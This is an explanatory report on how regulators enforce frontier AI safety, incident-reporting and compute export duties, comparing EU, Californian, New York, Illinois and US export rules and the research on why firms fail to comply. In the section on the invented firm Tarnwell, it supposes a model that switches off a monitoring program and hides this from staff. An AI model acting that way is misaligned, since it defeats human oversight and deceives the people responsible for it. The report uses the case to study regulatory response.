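# How governments get AI developers and cloud compute providers to comply with safety and reporting duties

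## The duties, the firms that owe them and why firms fail to comply

Frontier AI regulation governs the companies that train the most capable AI models and, increasingly, the companies that supply their computing power. Since 2025, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed or begun to apply rules that require developers to document their models, manage severe risks and report serious incidents. The US Department of Commerce has added a rule for compute providers, which rent out computing power in data centres, and for the companies that sell them chips. Researchers have long studied how governments get factories, farms and banks to comply with regulation. AI is unusual because there are few firms and officials can see very little of what happens inside them.

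Few developers owe these duties. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), the Illinois law is likely to cover only a handful of companies today, though more may meet its threshold as computing gets cheaper. Compute providers are more numerous, and the group changes faster. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips within a few years, as companies there built data centres to serve customers in China.

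Developers and compute providers both know far more about their own conduct than the state does. A developer has its training logs, its safety test results and its engineers' messages about problems with a model. The state has a published document, which may be redacted to protect trade secrets and security. It learns of an incident from the developer only if the developer notices it, recognises that it is reportable and reports it. A compute provider knows how many chips a customer rents and who pays the bill, but often not what the customer runs on them.

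### Training compute as a legal threshold

The AI Act and the three state laws pick out the most capable models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. For the usual design of language model, engineers estimate it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. The formula multiplies by six because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct it. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the state laws' threshold of 10^26. The total can also be estimated from the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15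 operations a second at its peak. If a training run sustains 40 per cent of that, 25,000 such chips reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days.

The figure of 10^26 is older than the state laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it matches the threshold in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which attached reporting requirements to models of that size. Lawmakers like the measure for practical reasons, which are close to the criteria California's SB 53 sets for the state Department of Technology's yearly review of the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025).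 Training compute lets a developer know early, because the company has to budget for chips before the run begins, and it reduces the test to one number. Outsiders can check that number only roughly, from chip purchases, electricity use or a cloud provider's records. Compute is also a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes a less accurate one as training methods improve.

The state laws count the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a company downloads a model that another firm trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Read literally, the definition seems to include the original run no matter who carried it out, which would make the second company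 a frontier developer even though its own project was fairly modest. Its lawyers could argue that the legislature meant only the developer's own computing.

The EU sets a lower threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, though the provider may contest the presumption. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore subject to the heavier EU duties but falls outside all three state laws.

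The export rule instead sets its threshold in total processing performance (TPP), which measures how fast chips can calculate. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The rule applies above 12 million TPP, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts at about 750 H100 chips. At the same 40 per cent efficiency, 750 of those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The export rule therefore covers some customers who rent too little capacity to train a frontier model as the state laws define it.

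### The five regimes

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat most of California's definitions almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the three laws together a de facto national standard, since the developers operate in all three states. The laws differ on deadlines, registration, audits and penalties. Wilson Sonsini (2026), also a law firm, gives the dates and fines for the European rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the start date of the export rule, which is administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

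| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for models with systemic risk (presumption above 10^25 operations) | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data. With systemic risk also: model evaluations, risk mitigation, cybersecurity, reports of serious incidents without undue delay | AI Office of the European Commission | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
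| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); extra duties for large ones (group revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year) | All: transparency report with each new model; incident report within 15 days, or 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent. Large: published safety framework; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes reports; Attorney General sues | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
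| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | As California, but incident report within 72 hours (24 hours where danger is imminent). Large: also a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
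| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As New York, with the disclosure statement every year. Large: also an annual independent audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General sues | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| US export rule on remote access to chips | Suppliers of advanced chips, and data centres anywhere that give more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China | Obtain a licence; check who owns and controls customers; keep records | BIS | 19 November 2026; data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence | $374,474 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if higher |

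The effective date listed for California follows from the state's general rule that an ordinary statute takes effect on 1 January after its enactment. The dollar figure for export violations comes from the unsigned Compute Law Blog, a weak source. The alternative, twice the transaction's value, comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and matters more for a large shipment of chips.

Sources disagree about when some of the Illinois duties take effect. The National Law Review summary says incident reports, transparency reports and whistleblower protections start in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine says the whistleblower duties start in January 2027, along with the disclosure statement. The statute supports the earlier date. Its last section puts the whole Act into effect on 1 January 2027, and only the duties to have a framework and an audit start in 2028. During 2027, a large developer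 must therefore summarise risk assessments conducted under its framework before Illinois requires it to have one, though in practice California and New York already will.

The reporting deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California allows 15 days from the discovery of the incident. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's deadline runs from that same point or from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that waits until its internal investigation ends can therefore report late in Illinois and New York. The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police.

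A smaller frontier developer, with revenue below $500 million, owes transparency reports and incident reports in all three states. But the main civil-penalty clauses in California, New York and the engrossed version of the Illinois bill apply only to large frontier developers, so officials can't use the fines in the table against smaller ones. They have to rely mostly on other means, which may include other legal action by an attorney general.

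Federal duties may also replace the state ones. California and New York let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. Illinois allows this for its whole Act if the federal standard also requires independent audits. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill intended to create a uniform national standard.

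### Compliance, enforcement and enforcement tools

A firm complies with a duty in form when it produces the document, filing or procedure that the rule requires. It complies in substance when its conduct achieves the rule's purpose. For example, a large developer that posts a safety framework covering all ten subjects that SB 53 lists has complied in form. It complies in substance only if its staff run the assessments the framework describes and its managers hold a model back when the results call for it.

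SB 53 requires a large developer to implement and comply with its framework as well as publish it. But the law leaves most of the content to the developer, so a company can write a lenient framework and follow it faithfully. A regulator who confirms this has learned little about safety. Officials can check that the framework has the required sections by reading it on the company's website. To check whether the company follows it, they need records from inside the firm or accounts from people who were there.

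Enforcement here means everything a public authority does to get firms to comply, including advice and punishment. Some lawyers use the word only for penalties and court cases, which makes it hard to discuss the rest of a regulator's work. An enforcement tool is a single measure, such as a letter telling a company that it must register, a formal demand for documents or a fine. A requirement can be both a duty and a tool. Illinois, for example, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, and the auditor's report, which goes to the state with redactions, gives officials evidence they would otherwise have to gather themselves.

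### Four causes of non-compliance

Regulators have long argued over whether to treat firms as offenders or as clients. Robert Kagan and John Scholz, in *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies* (1984), traced the argument to three views of why companies break rules. The first is that companies are amoral calculators, which break a rule when the profit exceeds the likely punishment. The second is that they are political citizens, generally willing to obey the law but resistant to rules or orders they consider unreasonable. The third is that they are incompetent organisations, whose managers mean to comply but fail because they do not supervise staff, foresee risks or keep up with the law.

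The inspector's job is different under each picture. If the firm is a calculator, the inspector needs to act as a police officer who detects and punishes violations. If it is a political citizen, the inspector acts more like a politician, who listens to objections, explains the rule and sometimes compromises. If it is an incompetent organisation, the inspector can act as a consultant. Kagan and Scholz thought that each picture was partly true and that an agency relying on only one would often fail. For example, strictly punishing a cooperative firm that has a reasonable objection could make it hostile.

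Søren Winter and Peter May later tested such motives in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (2001), a study of Danish farmers under rules that protect the environment from agriculture. They distinguished calculated motives (weighing costs against the risk of punishment), normative motives (a sense of duty to obey) and social motives (wanting other people's approval). They also considered whether farmers knew the rules and could follow them. They found that awareness of the rules played a critical part, and that normative and social motives mattered as much as calculated ones.

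The size of the effects found on Danish farms will not carry over to frontier developers with legal departments, but the distinction between knowing a rule and being able to follow it will. Kagan and Scholz had grouped both problems under incompetence. If they are separated, the two bodies of work give four causes of noncompliance: a firm does not know its duty, cannot meet it, reads it differently from the regulator, or judges that it will gain more by breaking it.

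The best-known developers are unlikely to be ignorant of their duties, because their lobbyists followed these bills through the legislatures. Ignorance is more plausible among firms that are newly covered by a law or based outside the jurisdiction that passed it. The revenue test counts affiliates, so an acquisition can turn a developer into a large frontier developer at the start of the next year without any change in its models. New York's law applies to models that operate even partly in the state, so a developer with headquarters elsewhere may still be covered, according to a guide to the RAISE Act in the National Law Review (2026). A data-centre operator in Thailand may never have dealt with BIS. A firm can also know that a law exists but be wrong about what it contains. A developer that planned by the mistaken Illinois dates would miss a year of incident reports. The remedy is to get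 information to the right person, through outreach and a register that shows officials which firms are still missing from it.

Inability looks similar from outside, but information alone won't fix it. To report within 72 hours, a firm needs engineers who recognise that an event may be reportable, and someone with authority who hears of it and decides what to do, perhaps over a weekend. A company that has grown quickly may have no set way for its engineers to reach that person. Sometimes the shortage is outside the firm. In Illinois, an auditor must have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. If few such auditors exist in 2028, a developer that is willing to comply might not find one. Guidance with worked examples and templates helps, as does a grace period. An audit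 of internal procedures can locate the fault and show whether a firm that says it can't comply is really unable to.

Disagreement over what a rule means has already produced a large case. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule did not expressly address Chinese companies that rented time on chips in countries such as Malaysia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations, and that the agency had lobbied for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. Many firms concluded that renting was lawful.

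According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered such arrangements. BIS (2026) itself describes the new rule as aligning controls on remote access more closely with existing controls on physical shipments. Given the earlier advice, the firms' reading of the 2023 rule is hard to dismiss as a pretext. Publishing an interpretation in 2023 would have taken BIS little effort and would have shown which companies continued the arrangements regardless.

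The developer laws leave similar room for interpretation. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, so a document may satisfy California's wording but not New York's. Guidance on how the regulator reads the text is the right response to honest doubt of this kind, followed where necessary by a request for the firm's reasoning. If the firm understands the regulator's reading but objects on principle, as Kagan and Scholz's political citizen does, an explanation may not be enough, and the parties then need a negotiation, an amendment or a court ruling. Wilson Sonsini reports that the European AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to keep its formal powers for concerns that remain unresolved. That order makes sense if most early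 failures come from doubt or inability, but otherwise it delays enforcement.

Calculation is the cause for which penalties exist. In its simplest form, a firm breaks a rule when

B > p × (F + R)

where B is what the firm gains from the breach, p is the chance that the authority detects and proves it, F is the fine, and R stands for other losses that follow exposure, such as customers or staff who leave. With a fine of $1 million, an even chance of detection and no other losses, any breach worth more than $500,000 pays. A few weeks' head start on a competitor could be worth far more than that to a large developer, which is why the caps in the table may carry little weight by themselves. The inequality also shows where each tool acts. Audits, information requests and protection for whistleblowers raise p; higher penalties raise F, and publication raises R. Control through compute providers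 works differently, since a company that loses access to chips loses part of B.

Winter and May's social motives also enter the calculation through R, because a developer may care about its standing with customers, employees and other laboratories even when the fine is trivial. Normative motives, which they also describe, do not fit into the inequality. Some managers comply because it is the law, and a regulator who assumes that every manager weighs costs and benefits will overlook these managers.

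### One missed report at an invented firm

Suppose a developer called Tarnwell had revenue of $600 million last year, has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and sells it in New York. In March 2027, while in use inside the company, the model switches off a monitoring program and hides this from staff. An engineer writes up the incident the same day. DIGIT receives no report within 72 hours, and three weeks later a former employee tells the office what happened.

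At that point DIGIT can see only that a report is missing, and any of the four causes could explain why. Tarnwell's managers may not have realised that last year's revenue and the latest training run had brought the company under the law. The engineer's note may have sat in a queue that nobody in the legal department reads. Counsel may have read the note and concluded that the event didn't meet the definition, which for deception of this kind requires a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Or the managers may have known they had to report and kept quiet because a product launch was two weeks away.

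DIGIT assumes the last of these and refers the case to the Attorney General, who sues and wins $1 million, the maximum for a first violation and about 0.17 per cent of Tarnwell's annual revenue. But the note was stuck in the queue. The fine might prompt the board to look for the fault, but the judgment does not identify where the note got stuck. If nobody finds out, the next report will be late too. Tarnwell's lawyers also have a reason to advise engineers to write less down, which would make the next incident harder for everyone to find. DIGIT could have found the fault within days, and for much less than the cost of a lawsuit, by requesting the incident log and the internal reporting procedure.

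The opposite mistake is just as wasteful. If Tarnwell's managers did conceal the incident to protect the launch, and DIGIT responds with a workshop on how to fill in the form, the workshop teaches them nothing new about the law. The product still launches on schedule, and the firm learns that concealment brings no immediate penalty.

Fairly ordinary company records would distinguish these cases. The National Law Review guide advises developers to record when the relevant facts became known, who assessed the event and when the company decided whether to report. Such a record would show whether a note never left engineering, a legal opinion was written in good time, or executives met and chose to wait. But Tarnwell holds all of this evidence, and DIGIT has none of it when the former employee calls.

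## Registration and outreach to firms that do not know they are covered

DIGIT could make sense of the former employee's call only because it already knew who Tarnwell was. If Tarnwell had never contacted the office, officials would first have had to establish that it trained a model above the threshold, that its group earned more than $500 million and that the model ran in New York. Regulators find covered firms by requiring them to identify themselves or by searching for them. The frontier AI laws rely heavily on firms identifying themselves. They use several procedures, all often called registration, which differ in what a firm must declare and in what happens if it declares nothing.

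### Notification, registration and filing before launch

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations or the provider knows that it will. The provider can argue in the same notification that the model carries no systemic risk despite its size. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to models it has missed, but this still depends on someone noticing the training run.

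According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names, its addresses and three contact people. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did in the past five years. Illinois asks for nearly the same information. Neither state requires companies to list their models or how much computing they used to train them, although both regulators may ask for more.

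A large developer that operates in New York without filing a disclosure statement breaks the law every day, but it can still operate because nobody checks the register before its models are used there. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge the firm $1,000 a day plus the costs it should have paid. The daily charge would total $365,000 over a full year, or about 0.07 per cent of the revenue of a company just over the threshold. The Attorney General may also be able to seek up to $1 million, since that penalty applies when a large developer fails to transmit a required document, and a disclosure statement is arguably one.

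The daily penalty also has a drafting flaw. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term missing from the definitions in the New York State Senate text. The Illinois General Assembly used the same phrase in its penalty clause. A court would probably take it to mean a frontier model that belongs to a large developer, but a firm could contest the penalty because the term is undefined.

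China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launching. In practice, officials review test results before the service opens, so the procedure works much like a licence. The authorities can suspend a service that launches without completing this procedure, or have access to a foreign one blocked. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, had counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024.

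Under the Chinese measures, a company that stays silent loses its market until it comes forward, but officials can hold up every launch, including harmless ones. The measures also leave out models that a company uses only internally, whereas New York's definition of a frontier developer applies once a firm has started a large enough training run.

### New York's portal

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, giving large developers a little over seven weeks to register by the 1 January 2027 deadline, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). WRFA, a local radio station, had reported in September that registration was coming and that DIGIT had made its first full-time hire. To register, a company sets up access to the portal, confirms that the person using it may act for the company and submits the statement. The National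 Law Review guide suggests that legal, finance and corporate governance staff share the job.

The Paypers reported that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November and that the unit was still hiring. But prosecutors can pursue an unregistered firm only after someone notices that it has not registered.

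The law gives outsiders some help in spotting developers that have not filed, because DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have, without their contact details. A competitor that has paid its share of the costs has a reason to check the list, and so do journalists and an unlisted developer's own engineers.

The list will not include smaller frontier developers, because they don't have to register. DIGIT may first learn of such a company when it reports an incident, if it knows that it has to. California has no register.

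The disclosure section also gives newly covered firms no grace period. If a developer's revenue passes $500 million in December 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and needs a statement on file that day, probably before its accountants have closed the books.

### Who might not know

Outreach is contact that a regulator starts to tell firms that a duty exists and may apply to them. It is meant to catch firms that do not know they are covered early. Guidance, by contrast, explains what the duty means to anyone who reads it.

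A letter is the cheapest form of outreach. It gives a named company dated notice, which makes it hard for the company to plead ignorance later. Some letters also create a duty. BIS can send an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on the recipient alone, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. A briefing reaches many firms at once and lets them ask questions, but most of the people who attend already suspect that the law applies to them. Help desks, such as the AI Act Service Desk that the Commission opened in October 2025, have the same limitation, because they only help firms that know enough to ask. A visit costs the most, but it lets an official check whether anyone at the firm has read the letter.

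These measures are of little use for OpenAI or Anthropic, which were named in the first news reports about the portal, but the firms whose coverage is in doubt are less well known.

Firms that modify other companies' models are probably the hardest cases. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses or hosts someone else's model, or builds applications on it. The position of a company that retrains the model is less clear, because there is doubt about whether the original developer's computing counts towards the state threshold. Such a company could read New York's definition carefully and still not know whether it has to register.

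The EU sets a clearer threshold in its rules for general-purpose AI. In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines saying that a firm that modifies a model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. The firm can check whether it has crossed the threshold if it knows the original figure, which developers often keep secret.

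Foreign developers are harder to reach. If a company abroad publishes its model's weights, the files that contain what the model has learned, anyone in New York can download and run them. The developer may then owe duties in New York without having an office or a paying customer there. The EU requires most providers based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the Union, which gives the AI Office a contact for the firms that comply. Small compute providers may be easier to reach, since the new export rule requires chip suppliers to notify their buyers.

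### Whether outreach can work on them

Outreach succeeds only if the firm is unaware of its duty, the regulator can find it, someone there understands the message, and the firm then acts on it. Some firms drop out at each step, so the total gain can be small even if no single step goes especially badly. For example, if 20 covered firms have not come forward, ten might be unaware of their duty. If the regulator finds five of those ten, four understand its letter, and two act on it, outreach has gained two firms out of 20.

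Firms that carry out very large training runs should be easy to find. A company that runs tens of thousands of chips for months leaves traces in chip orders and electricity use, and Epoch AI keeps a public database with estimates of how much computing known models took. A regulator could draw up a first list of firms in a day or two. Firms that modify existing models leave fewer traces because someone else did most of the computing.

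Working out whether a firm is covered takes information from several departments. Engineers know how much computing the company used, the finance department knows its affiliates' revenue, and lawyers have to judge its connection to New York. If a letter goes to only one of them, the recipient may give a confident but wrong answer. The National Law Review guide advises developers to write a coverage memorandum that records all three points, along with any exceptions they rely on.

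Experiments in older fields have tested whether telling people about a duty changes what they do. For *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, Gerlinde Fellner, Rupert Sausgruber and Christian Traxler (2013) worked with the agency that collects Austria's television licence fee to send different letters to about 50,000 people who had no licence and might have owed the fee. Compared with no letter, any letter raised registrations by roughly seven percentage points. A warning about detection added about one point more, and appeals to fairness or to what other people do added nothing. The gain from sending a letter was large for the cost of postage, but most recipients still didn't register, and some of them may have had no television. The letter also showed people that the agency had their name, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new knowledge from the effect of fear of getting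 caught.

An experiment in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, separated the two better. Gustavo Henrique de Andrade, Miriam Bruhn and David McKenzie (2014), in *A Helping Hand or the Long Arm of the Law?*, randomly divided unregistered businesses into groups. Some received information on how to register, and others also got free registration and a year of help from an accountant. Neither offer increased registration, but a visit from a municipal inspector made the firms that actually received one 21 to 27 percentage points more likely to register.

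In *The Demand for, and Consequences of, Formalization among Informal Firms in Sri Lanka*, Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff (2013) also found that explaining the procedure and refunding the fee did not increase registration. Offering a payment worth half a month's to a month's profit for the median firm led about a fifth of firms to register, and offering two months' profit led about half to register. Most of the owners who hadn't registered seem to have decided it wasn't worth it. A frontier developer may decide the same, since registering means admitting that the whole law applies to it.

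Well-advised recipients may also respond in ways the sender did not intend. In 1995, Minnesota's tax authority told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian (2001) reported in *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* that recipients on low and middle incomes then tended to declare more than a comparison group, while those on high incomes tended to declare less. The researchers suggested that wealthy taxpayers and their advisers treated the audit as a negotiation and opened with a low figure. The study is weak evidence about outreach because the letter threatened taxpayers rather than explaining their duties, but it may still be relevant to large AI developers, which have at least as many advisers.

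The environmental evidence is weaker. Winter and May found in a survey that awareness of the rules mattered for Danish farmers' compliance, but farmers who already meant to comply may have taken more trouble to learn the rules. Compliance-assistance programmes that firms volunteer for are hard to evaluate for a similar reason, because factories that ask for help differ from those that don't.

### Local Law 144

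New York City has tried letting firms decide for themselves whether an AI law applies to them. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results on their website and notify candidates. The auditor compares how different groups fare by sex, race and ethnicity, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US discrimination practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city law sets no minimum and only requires employers to publish the figure.

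Whether a tool falls under the law depends partly on how an employer uses it. The city's rules apply if the tool's score is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other single factor, or overrides a conclusion reached another way. Two employers can use identical software, yet one owes no audit because its managers give slightly more weight to the interview. Outsiders can't see how the score is weighted. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, did not set up a central collection of audits, and the law did not empower it to investigate without a complaint.

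*NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black) describes an early search that found audit results from just five companies. Wright, Muenster and colleagues ran a larger search about five months after the law took effect, reported in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports (about 5 per cent) and 13 notices (about 3 per cent).

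Wright and colleagues couldn't tell which employers the law applied to, so they did not conclude that 95 per cent of employers had broken it. They used the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no evidence that an employer complied but lacks the information to say that it broke the law.

The explanations in *Null Compliance* for a missing audit or notice fit the causes of non-compliance from the previous section quite well. An employer may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, which could reflect honest doubt or a convenient reading. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may be keeping a finished audit private to limit its legal risk. In the remaining cases, the employer has done little or nothing wrong. It may use no such tool, send its notices by email or post, or have posted the documents where nobody can find them.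 A letter announcing the law would help employers that hadn't heard of it but do little in the other cases.

Outreach might even make some employers less likely to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the highest possible penalty at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, while a discrimination case built on a bad audit could cost far more. Employers that take legal advice may learn of both risks. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, which could be because employers with worse results kept them private or because the tools were mostly fair.

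Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published, and job applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer used. New York State's Comptroller then audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller published the audit in December 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the city had trouble spotting violations, particularly when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

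*Local Law 144 statistics*, an undated page from AI Audits USA, is a weak source but has the most telling figures. City officials examined 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's team examined the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. Those instances are unproven, and a single company may account for several. But both teams reviewed the same employers, who had the same reasons to keep quiet, so secrecy can't explain the difference. The city had not looked hard enough, and it has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

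Frontier AI regulators start from a better position. Their main test for coverage is numerical rather than based on a manager's habits, and so few firms could plausibly be covered that DIGIT could write to all of them in an afternoon. A well-known developer missing from the public list would also be easier to notice than one silent employer among thousands in New York City.

Null compliance will still occur among modifiers, private companies with unpublished revenue, and the smaller developers that never have to register. The AI Office already has to interpret the silence of the 30 or more firms that took no part in its informal dialogues. A regulator can reduce the problem by requiring firms either to register or to explain why they think they need not. The coverage memorandum could serve as the explanation. However, New York's daily penalty for false information applies to what a firm puts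 in its disclosure statement, so a company that wrongly answers that it has nothing to disclose might escape the penalty.

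## Guidance, codes of practice and grace periods

A developer that has registered with DIGIT or notified the AI Office still has to work out what its duties require. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify how many tests to run or what result should stop a launch. Regulators fill such gaps with guidance that explains how they interpret a duty and what they will accept as compliance.

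### Legal weight

People often use "guidance" loosely for several instruments that a court would treat differently.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Legal weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | A legislature, or an agency with power to make rules | Firms must obey it and courts enforce it | Article 55 of the AI Act |
| Guidance | The regulator | Binds neither firms nor courts, but shows how the regulator will enforce | The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI |
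| Code of practice | Often outside experts or industry, with the regulator's approval | Voluntary; a firm can use it to show compliance | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Usually voluntary; under the AI Act, meeting a harmonised European standard creates a presumption of compliance | The standards that the Act expects to take over from the Code |
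| Safe harbour | A legislature, or a regulator with power to grant one | A firm that follows the stated method counts as compliant | Illinois's acceptance of a designated federal standard |

A company that signs the EU Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the Code is not a safe harbour. The AI Office checks whether the company follows it, and a court could still decide that the Act required more.

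Guidance can extend a reporting duty beyond what the law clearly covers, as with the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". Lawmakers wrote the definition for finished AI systems, and it covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. A cyberattack that damages nothing physical may fall outside it, but the Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the guidelines and the Code together are the most authoritative reading until a court rules, although neither is binding. A developer that did not report such a breach could argue in court, perhaps successfully, that the Commission had read the Act too broadly.

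Regulators can also revise guidance much faster than a legislature can amend a law. This helps when the technology changes, but it makes guidance less dependable, as firms found when they relied on BIS's earlier advice about cloud computing.

### The EU's sequence

The EU meant to give developers guidance well before their duties began, but published it late. The Code of Practice was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July (Jackson 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). The Commission's guidelines followed on 18 July, after a consultation on a draft in April (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*). The duties took effect on 2 August, so developers had 23 days to study the Code and 15 to study the guidelines.

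Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, and its safety and security chapter is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a company sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model.

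According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office checks signatories mainly against the Code. A company that refuses to sign must show compliance another way, for instance with a gap analysis that compares its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code still affects these companies because the AI Office uses it as a benchmark. Companies can also sign only some chapters, in which case they lose the benefits of signing only for the duties that the other chapters cover.

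Euronews (2025) counted about 26 early signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, the largest European developer. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) now lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the list does not record who left or why.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". According to TechInformed, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest as "overreach". TechInformed also found no Chinese company on the first list of signatories. Meta and xAI knew the rules and objected to them in public, much as Kagan and Scholz's political citizen does, but both must still meet every duty in the Act.

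For the next year, the AI Office could not fine developers. It held technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff asked companies how they assess and reduce risk and pressed them to improve. Signatories that had not yet carried out every measure, such as the demanding cybersecurity ones, could expect the office to treat them as acting in good faith. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* names no practice that any developer changed because of the dialogues, so outsiders can't tell how well they worked.

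Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk, impose fines and have a model taken off the market.

### What developers did before fines were possible

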